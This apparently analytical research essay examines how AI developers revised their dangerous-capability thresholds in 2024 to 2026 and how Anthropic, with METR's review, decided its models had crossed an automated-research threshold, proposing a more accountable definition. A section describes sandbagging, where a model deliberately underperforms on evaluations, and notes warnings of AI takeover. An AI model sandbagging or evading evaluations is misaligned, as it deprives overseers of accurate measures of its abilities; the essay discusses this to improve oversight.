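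Google DeepMind has mostly changed which dangers its framework covers. The first version, in May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. The company dropped that level in February 2025 and added levels for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. Since the two companies had access to much the same research, at least one of these opposite changes must reflect something other than the evidence, such as a different view of what a framework is for.

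Some edits don't clearly make a threshold stricter or looser. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold for biological weapons described help for a non-expert, while its later wording describes the expected harm that actors with low to medium resources could add. The later wording covers an expert with few resources, whom the earlier wording left out, but no longer covers a non-expert with ample resources. Expected harm also depends on how many people would try, which was not a factor in the earlier wording. Comparing the two texts shows that the threshold changed, but not whether a given model is now more or less likely to meet it.

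### What outside readers have caught

Volunteers and small organisations have found several changes that the companies did not point out. In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed that OpenAI's new framework no longer required it to test fine-tuned versions of its models. OpenAI's published list of changes omitted this one. A month earlier, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had found that Anthropic had removed from its website commitments it made to the Biden White House. The removal did not affect a threshold, and Anthropic soon replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section about them.

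Zinner used three versions of the prospectus for selling shares that Anthropic filed in October and November 2026, a document that a company can't word casually. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not identify an acceleration in its research until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. In the version of 10 November, it dropped the statement that no current model exceeded the automated-research threshold and disclosed that it had now met that threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who followed only the policy would have missed the news.

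Outside readers also make mistakes. In the comments on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic withdrew a charge that Anthropic had quietly changed its autonomy threshold in 2024, apologised, and corrected the claim elsewhere. The dispute was about whether passing half of the 2023 tasks had been the threshold itself or only an early warning, and a clearer original text would have settled it quickly. The critic concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, but still thought the company had either chosen a poor early-warning test or come to consider the tasks easy without explaining this in its report.

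### Drift or correction

The table sorts the main edits by their effect, their timing and the notice that came with them.

| Edit | Effect | Timing | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: autonomy becomes a checkpoint | Harder to trigger safeguards | After a year of use | Reason given |
| Anthropic, October 2024: automated research added | New trigger | No obvious event | Reason given |
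| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion removed | Trigger gone | The day before it released its o3 model | Reason given |
| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded | Weaker safeguard | Eight days before the standard applied | Called minor; reason in changelog |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: manipulation added | New trigger | No obvious event | Announced |
| Anthropic, February 2026: entry-level researcher dropped | Trigger gone | Two weeks after Anthropic found it hard to rule out | Rewrite announced; no separate reason in changelog |
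| Anthropic, April 2026: new baseline and staff test | Mixed | Five weeks after the rewrite | Called minor on website, partly substantive in changelog |
| Anthropic, May 2026: novel weapons reworded | Mixed | No obvious event | Short reason and redline |
| Anthropic, July 2026: second comparison added | Harder to trigger | A week before the cut-off date of a Risk Report | Detailed reason and redline |

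The timing of the edits is the best evidence for drift. Four of them came within about two weeks of a time when the old wording mattered, and each of the four removed a trigger, made one harder to meet, or weakened a safeguard. Companies added the two new triggers when nothing obvious depended on them.

The most striking change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its test of whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had written that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. METR reports that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Five of them did not at first choose the answer that such a replacement was unlikely within three months.

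But Anthropic had little to gain from dropping the entry-level researcher threshold. Crossing it would have required level 3 security, which the company already had, and a written case about misaligned models, which it had already promised for every clearly more capable model. The February rewrite also added a threshold for sabotage, Anthropic's main concern about models at the entry-level researcher's level. A company trying to avoid a threshold's requirements would probably have dropped a more demanding one first.

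The timing of a revision is also weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because people usually discover that a definition is flawed when they have to apply it. While models were weak, nobody needed to know whether "progress" meant output or productivity. Even if every revision were an honest correction, many would come just before or after a difficult decision. Anthropic's July 2026 revision fits this explanation fairly well. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by the middle of that month, so the company was revising the wording when it was a close call whether they had. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met even though the new wording had made it harder to meet, which a company bent on avoiding the threshold would be very unlikely to do.

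GovAI argues more broadly for correction, saying that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than leave promises in place that it won't keep. It also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The case for correction is stronger for promises about what a company will do, such as pausing, than for definitions, because a company can describe a dangerous ability accurately even if it can't promise to respond to it.

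Even if each correction to a threshold is sincere and well argued, a series of them will also tend to make thresholds harder to meet. A threshold that seems likely to trigger too early exposes the company to delays and expense, so its staff have a strong reason to look for flaws in the wording. They have little reason to do so when a threshold is likely to trigger too late, because it causes them no immediate trouble. This explanation fits the record better than bad faith does, though nine edits are too few to establish it.

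A developer could provide better evidence by applying both the old and the new wording to its next model. The NIF team made this kind of comparison when it reported that its August 2021 shot had ignited but did not meet the 1997 definition of ignition. For the July edit, Anthropic would have to publish its estimate of progress without AI alongside its actual rate of progress. Readers could then see whether the edit had changed any decision yet and, if so, which one.

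## How crossings are decided, and what follows

Publishing both figures would help only if Anthropic can measure them. People also disagree about whether a developer can ever show that its models have crossed a threshold, or whether the decision is always a matter of discretion, however carefully the developer words the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI made several such decisions in 2025 and 2026, some of them about models very close to the threshold.

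### Safeguards without a finding

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 protections. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company wrote that it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day with the older level 2 protections, so someone had to judge that only Opus 4 was too close to the threshold.

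OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. It treated the system as High in biology and applied the matching safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

Suppose a safeguard costs C, and going without it after a crossing would cause harm valued at H on average. If the safeguard would prevent all of that harm, it is worth applying whenever the probability of a crossing is above C/H. If H is a hundred times C, that threshold is 1%. Filters on a narrow set of biology questions cost little compared with the harm from an attack, so they are worth applying as soon as a crossing can't be ruled out. A long pause in development costs far more, so a company would want much stronger evidence before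 pausing. Because the company pays C while the public would bear most of H, a company that counts only its own losses will wait too long to act.

Neither company has published how unlikely a crossing must be before it considers one ruled out, so each still has discretion when it acts on precaution. It no longer has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, but it does have to decide how sure it must be that the model hasn't.

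Activating a safeguard also does not guarantee that it works. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests, had a gap it had failed to notice for 11 months. It then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report.

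### The survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, meaning models scored so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguished a capable model from a dangerous one. The company still had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, a grade it calls L4. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, which METR examined in detail.

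The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could do an L4's whole job. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who each put it at 1%. By the calculation above, an answer of "under 50%" justifies going without a safeguard only if the safeguard costs at least half as much as the harm it would prevent.

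Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection or had been forecasting an easier or different threshold. It then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

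Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, though some of the 11 who chose the lowest answer may have misread the question too. This kind of follow-up can only reduce the number of worrying answers. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a questionnaire.

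The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Its title referred to "ASL 4", the safety level that a crossing might have required, and staff read at the start that the survey was a main input on ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR did not think it improper to mention the survey's purpose, but suspected that the framing would make employees somewhat more likely to understate the model's abilities.

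A sample of 16 is also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had chosen the lowest answer at first, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed with them (at 95% confidence). Of the actual sample, 31% disagreed at first.

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. Anthropic's staff may have overrated AI in the same way, but the framing of the survey would have led them to underrate it. Nobody can tell which error was larger, so the survey is weak evidence in either direction.

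METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that anyone had used the model to automate a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but were not enough. With only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

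This supports Anthropic's judgement more than its method. Months of public use can reassure a reviewer in April, but a company deciding in February whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet. The survey might well have produced the same reassuring summary even if Opus 4.6 had been able to replace a researcher.

METR also pointed out that Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for every other field without explaining why AI research would be automated first. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer such as "<1% chance", as well as measures that give earlier warning, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency. The first three changes would take almost no effort, so the difficulty of measuring AI isn't a good reason to omit them.

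### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. By then it had reworded the threshold to cover AI replacing all its research staff or doubling the rate of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, and that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though in ai.rud.is's view with noticeably less conviction, because the company's best task-based tests were now saturated.

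The remaining measures gave conflicting results for one of the most important models. Model 2, which Anthropic planned to use only internally, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. But on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of ordinary progress. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had deliberately not given Model 2 a broad set of general skills. If he is right, the index understated the model's abilities most in the area that mattered for the threshold.

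Anthropic wrote in its public report that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR had read the private version and calculated from the figures there that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. A developer that has to report only which side of a threshold it is on can leave out how close it is to crossing.

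METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It described the threshold as an early warning, so crossing it would not necessarily mean that disaster was close.

### How METR estimated the pace

METR's wider assessment took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*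 (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so the benchmark data alone can't show whether the rate of progress had doubled. The estimate also varied with the choice of data and method.

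| What the estimate covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, in a system card before METR's report | About 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, including more internal ones | 1.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The first row comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which argues that the acceleration is hard to dismiss once the internal models are included. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

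METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work. AP (2026) did not mention the type of task when it summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

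METR compared the current pace with an average over 19 months, whereas Anthropic's policy compares it with the fastest pace that Anthropic had sustained without significant help from AI, and also with the pace it would expect now without such help. METR's public figures allow a rough estimate of the second comparison. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18. The current pace would then be about 1.6 times the pace without AI (1.9 / 1.18), which is short of a doubling.

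This doesn't show that Anthropic had failed to meet the threshold. The 80% is a guess, and progress without AI might have slowed below its old pace, which would raise the ratio. The full case may also be stronger than the public one, which Anthropic redacted. However, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so even people with nearly all the data would have had to use judgement.

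### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, wrote on 6 November that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She reduced the definition to two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Her summary leaves out the comparison with what progress would now be without AI, which gives 1.6 in the calculation above. It also leaves out the condition that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, though METR had found no obvious bottleneck to prevent this. She described the earlier period as the previous 12 months, not 19. Her reading is reasonable, but these differences show how an expert can reach a firm verdict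 by slightly simplifying the definition.

Cotra also explained why researchers must become much more than twice as fast for progress to double. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute triples once through more training compute and once through better algorithms. Doubling that to four triplings without faster growth in compute would require three triplings from better algorithms instead of one. Cotra used a range of two to three times for the required speed-up in algorithmic progress.

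Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling progress would then take nine times as much labour, and doubling it four times. Since the easiest ideas run out sooner when progress is faster, she raised her estimate of the labour needed to about ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

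The same reasoning works in reverse. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. Algorithms then improve twice as fast, giving two triplings instead of one, while training compute still gives one. The total rises from two triplings to three, so overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. A company could therefore truthfully report a factor of 4 for labour, 2 for algorithms or 1.5 for overall progress, but only the factor for overall progress is relevant to Anthropic's threshold.

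The first of these figures is also the hardest to interpret. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked what Anthropic meant by this. One possible meaning is that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought a gain of that kind very unlikely.

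### The system card and the determination

Anthropic took its final two positions within a day of each other.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Speed-up below a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
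| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amended prospectus | Anthropic had met it |

The last two statements can both be true because they have different subjects. In the system card, Anthropic judged a single model, Mythos 5.2, which did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff. Replacing them is one way to meet the threshold. The other way depends on the rate of progress across successive models, and it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner explains that Anthropic based the determination on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

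Expectations are worth including because Anthropic can benchmark a model only after doing the research behind it. If the pace of progress doubles in January and the resulting models arrive in June, a company that waits for their scores will have worked at the faster pace for months before its safeguards change.

But an expectation is much harder to check than a measurement. In the prospectus, Anthropic gave its conclusion but did not state which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts of future models' results. JT-60U's equivalent gain was also a prediction, but physicists could recalculate it from published measurements of the plasma.

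The policy's wording also sets no time limit for "expect", so a company that expects a doubling within five years and one that expects it next month could both claim to have met the threshold. A company could use this to declare a crossing far too early, but the greater danger is that it could expect a doubling for a long time without considering the expectation firm enough to declare. Anthropic went from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days, and outsiders can't tell whether the cause was new data, METR's report or a change of mind.

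The date of the crossing was therefore a matter of discretion, but the measurements limited what Anthropic could plausibly claim. By November it would have been hard to maintain that AI was contributing little, just as nobody could have maintained in 2023 that it had doubled the pace of research. Honest people could disagree about the date within a range of about four months, from roughly July to November. That is a short time for a policy document, but AI may be improving at twice its former rate, which makes four months a long time for the technology.

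### Changing the result without changing the definition

A developer can get a lower result without editing its threshold by making less effort to draw out a model's abilities. The number of tries alone can decide the outcome. Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, which fixed ten tries per task, a model that succeeded on 10% of its tries had a 77% chance of meeting the threshold. With one try per task, the chance would fall to less than 1%. If a policy let testers choose the number of tries, they could get either result under the same threshold.

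Outside testers often lack the time to improve on the company's effort. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten working days and ran only a few tests of its own, including one on open-ended research and another on training a small language model quickly. It could see the model's reasoning, which helps testers notice when a model gives up too early. Even so, it called its assessment preliminary because most of the evidence came from Anthropic. METR later had much better access, but limited access isn't the only obstacle to measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models published on 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

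A model can also lower its own result by doing worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that it would probably limit any catastrophic harm from widespread sandbagging. Mowshowitz agreed that the company would probably catch deliberate sandbagging over time. He was less confident that it would catch a model that does poor work because it lacks motivation. He thinks this clearly happens to some extent, but probably not enough to be a serious problem yet.

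Even a modest effect from how testers describe a task could matter near a threshold. Suppose a model completes 20% of the items in a test when testers present them as ordinary programming, but only 12% when they present them as a safety test. If the developer had set the threshold at 15%, the model would reach it only when the items were presented as ordinary programming.

Testers could run the same tasks under several descriptions and count the best score. This would reveal a gap between descriptions, but not a drop that was the same under all of them. The model's true limit might not be 20% either.

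Weak elicitation, leading survey questions and a model that deliberately underperforms all lower a score, and none of them shows up when comparing versions of the policy. Outsiders could find the first two fairly easily if the developer published the number of tries, the tools and the exact questions it used. Deliberate underperformance is harder to find because the developer itself may not know about it.

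### What the determination required

Once the threshold was met, Anthropic's own plan for automated research applied. The policy describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". In its prospectus, Anthropic gave a reason to keep such records when it warned that it might lose sight of processes that AI carries out, and that people might find those processes difficult to understand or control. The company also plans ambitious security research, along with alignment assessments that examine the models' inner workings and test the models under attack. It is to describe its progress in its Risk Reports.

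| Step | Status after 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Records and monitoring of critical AI development | Part of Anthropic's plan |
| Security research and alignment assessments | Part of Anthropic's plan |
| A strong argument that covers state-backed users, insiders and the models themselves | Recommended for the whole industry, with no promise to comply alone |
| Level 4 security | Required under the 2025 policy, but not now |
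| A pause in training or release | Not required by the determination |

The fourth row shows how much the consequence has changed. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised not to proceed without that security, but the November finding required only a set of projects. Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models later that month.

It is also unclear whether the determination requires an external review. The policy requires one only for a heavily redacted Risk Report on a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, the requirement may not apply to any existing model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review anyway, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic could settle the question by stating whether the requirement applies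 to its current models.

Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and that more reports would follow. That is reasonable for a forecast, but odd for a company that was supposed to have worked out the implications in its policy beforehand. In its defence, Anthropic declared the crossing before it had observed one in its current models, and did so in a legal document, where a careless claim could have serious consequences. It also gave METR access to internal data that no law required it to share.

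Critics mostly accepted the finding but disagreed about the response. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation and accepted that this required redactions, though he would have liked fewer. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went much further. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thought that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Anthropic's first policy had promised roughly the same thing if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards.

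## How to write a definition whose changes show

Much of the argument over Anthropic's November determination was about questions its threshold left open, such as how firm an expectation has to be and which models an external review would cover. A developer could settle most of these questions beforehand by filling in nine fields. For each field, the table gives a case that shows what can happen when the field is empty or vague.

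| Field | What to state | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What testers measure, and on what scale | Anthropic's readers couldn't tell whether "progress" meant better models or more productive staff |
| Measurement boundary | What the measurement includes | NIF's 2022 shot had a gain of 1.5 or 0.01, depending on which energy counted |
| Baseline | The level or rate for comparison, with dates | Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has none, so staff could compare each model with the last |
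| Elicitation standard | How hard testers must try | Some of Anthropic's early tests left out step-by-step reasoning |
| Evidence | Which results count | A survey of 16 staff became the main evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Decision-maker | Who can declare a crossing, or rule one out | In 2013 the head of NIF announced "scientific break-even" in a memo |
| Default | What to assume when the evidence is unclear | Waiting for proof about Astra would have cost OpenAI 25 days |
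| Consequence | What the developer must do after a crossing | Anthropic's automated-research threshold no longer requires level 4 security |
| Amendment rule | How the other eight fields can change | Anthropic swapped its 2023 autonomy tasks without notice |

Existing policies cover these fields unevenly. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that all twelve policies provide for updates but only seven commit to full elicitation.

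### A specimen threshold

The next table fills in every field for an illustrative threshold on AI-accelerated research. The numbers are invented, and no developer has adopted the threshold.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Points that the developer's best model gains per year on a named benchmark index, with a fixed scale |
| Measurement boundary | All the developer's models, released or not, each dated from the day most staff could use it |
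| Baseline | The average gain from March 2024 to October 2025, here 10 points a year; a crossing is twice that |
| Elicitation standard | Ten tries per task with the best tools available, and the same for two older models retested each year |
| Evidence | The estimate and its margin of error, published every six months; staff surveys can raise the estimate but not lower it |
| Decision-maker | The developer or an outside reviewer with full access can declare a crossing; both must agree to rule one out |
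| Default | Assume a crossing if its probability is at least 25%, or if there is no decision within 30 days |
| Consequence | Full logs of AI development work within 30 days, and no larger training run until the reviewer confirms that they work |
| Amendment rule | 60 days' notice, a redline and a reason; no loosening during a determination; results under both wordings for 12 months |

The quantity is the hardest field to fill. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does for temperature. This is a problem for any threshold based on doubling. Suppose a developer's best models score 100, 110 and 130 in successive years. The yearly gain has doubled from 10 points to 20, but on a logarithmic scale the second gain is only 1.75 times the first. Fixing the scale in the definition prevents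 a developer from quietly switching scales to change whether the threshold has been met, though the chosen scale may still be the wrong one.

Effective compute has a more natural unit, but it is always an estimate, because nobody uses older algorithms and more compute to match a new model. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) assumes that a team trying this would have about three months to adapt to the extra compute. The specimen uses an index because anyone with the scores can recalculate it.

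The choice of baseline dates can nearly determine the outcome. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A developer using an earlier baseline would have been close to a doubling soon afterwards, even if AI had done none of the research. If the developer's pace then doubled, it would be 3.8 times the earlier baseline but only twice a baseline set after the April 2024 speedup.

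On METR's public figures for October 2026, Anthropic would have crossed the specimen threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 and its margin of error imply roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio was at least 2, which is above the 25% cut-off. That cut-off treats a missed crossing as three times as bad as a false alarm, because at a 25% chance a false alarm is three times as likely. With this margin of error, an estimate of about 1.75 would be enough for a crossing. If the developer halved the margin, the estimate would have to reach about 1.87, so a developer that wants to avoid false alarms has a reason to measure more precisely.

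METR's interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing an assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A complete version of the specimen would also have to specify that assumption in advance. Otherwise the developer could wait for the scores and then pick an assumption that kept the result below the threshold.

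The specimen also requires the developer to publish its estimate, not just which side of the threshold it is on. In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed only the side. According to Brinsa, the company added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

### Three awkward cases

Suppose overall progress is flat but AI's share of it is rising. The developer gains 10 points this year, the same as its baseline, but estimates that it would have gained only 5 without AI because chips are scarce. Its ratio to the baseline is 1, so it has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic also chose, in July 2026, not to count such a case as a crossing. But if the shortage ended, the pace without AI returned to 10, and AI still doubled it, the developer would gain 20 points a year and cross almost immediately, with no logs in place.

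The specimen therefore needs an earlier trigger. The developer could start the logs and measure every three months once progress reaches 1.5 times its estimated pace without AI. Only the developer has most of the data for that estimate, so the estimate is too weak to justify halting a training run, but it can justify keeping records. Anthropic's policy already suggests that thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements, may be sensible.

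Saturated tests have a different effect, which is to make progress look slower than it is. If models improve by 20 points a year but half the tests can no longer show gains, the index might rise by only 10, making the ratio 1 instead of 2. Surveys are a poor replacement. A forum thread on wunan's page discusses a system card in which Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported a median speed-up of 2 and a mean above 3, so even the choice of average could change the result.

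The specimen definition also needs a rule for retiring tests. A test could stop counting once a model scores above 90% on it. If fewer than five tests remained for 90 days, the developer would have to assume that a model had crossed the threshold, which would give it a reason to commission harder tests early. The new tests would also have to be run on some older models so that the old and new scores could be linked.

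The specimen works better when an improved metric appears the month before a release. If the old index gives a ratio of 2.1 and the new one gives 1.6, the old index still applies because of the 60-day notice period, and the developer publishes both figures. The developer may end up applying safeguards it didn't need, but without the notice period it could choose a metric after seeing the results, and there is usually more than one available. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, so a developer looking for a reassuring result could have used the fourth.

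### Rules for amending the definition

The amendment rule protects every other field in the definition. Neither California's law nor Anthropic's policy guarantees outsiders time to object before a change takes effect. If Anthropic had given 60 days' notice when it published its new wording in July 2026, that wording would have taken effect in September, and the August Risk Report would have used the April wording.

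A developer could still tighten a threshold immediately. If the developer and the reviewer disagreed about whether an edit loosened the threshold, they would treat it as a loosening.

The stated reason for a change should include a case that the old wording got wrong and list the other kinds of case that the new wording would classify differently. Anthropic's July changelog included an example of the first kind, AI that merely keeps progress steady. But it didn't list some cases that the new wording also excludes, in which progress is faster than ever.

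A ban on loosening a threshold during a determination needs a fixed start, or the developer could delay the determination until it had finished editing. In the specimen, the ban runs from the end of each six-month measuring period until the developer and the reviewer have settled the result. If the ban were tied to releases instead, a company that releases a model every few weeks could never amend anything. Anthropic makes a milder promise about its roadmap of safety goals, which is to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. Its policy has no similar promise for thresholds.

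After an amendment takes effect, the developer uses the new wording to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. For the first 12 months, which cover two determinations, it also reports the result under the old wording. Readers can then see whether the amendment changed a decision, as they could with NIF's August 2021 shot. If the developer stops reporting this second result before the 12 months end, the old wording comes back into force.

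### What trial registration has achieved

Medical researchers already work under similar rules. Before a clinical trial starts, they record in a public, time-stamped register which outcomes they will measure and which one is primary. This is meant to stop them from reporting whichever outcome looks best. A useless drug with a 5% chance of appearing to work on each outcome has a 46% chance of appearing to work on at least one of 12 unrelated outcomes.

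Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each trial's reported outcomes with its pre-trial protocol or register entry, and accepted any declared changes. When they found undeclared discrepancies, they sent the journal a correction letter.

Across the 67 trials, authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added new outcomes but declared only about one in seven of them as new, leaving 365 undeclared, an average of more than five per trial.

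| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing a letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter. All five journals were listed as endorsing guidelines that require authors to declare changes to outcomes, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* denied ever having required authors to comply. Its editors also said that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. The guidelines let researchers change an outcome as long as they declare the change and give a reason. Editors at *Annals* nonetheless objected that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship",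 an argument that resembles the case for flexible AI thresholds.

Newer studies have found similar problems. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined 292 German trials completed between 2009 and 2017 and found that 55% had changed a primary outcome after the start and 23% had made a major change. In 14% of the trials, the changes were visible only in the register's history, so a reader who compared just the latest entry with the published paper would have found no discrepancy. Readers of AI policies could be misled in the same way if a developer kept only the current version of its policy online.

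*Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 27% of 285 trials on digestive and liver diseases, most often in the timing of measurement. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that 19 of 87 early COVID-19 trials had changed the primary outcome in the register, and that only eight of those changes were justified in the publication. These rates are not clearly better than the 31% that *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites from a 2009 study, though researchers count discrepancies differently.

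These figures don't measure how much switching there would be without registration, which may well have reduced it. Some changes have good reasons, but much of the switching was probably not innocent, because an earlier review cited by Goldacre and colleagues found that it favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials where researchers had assessed this.

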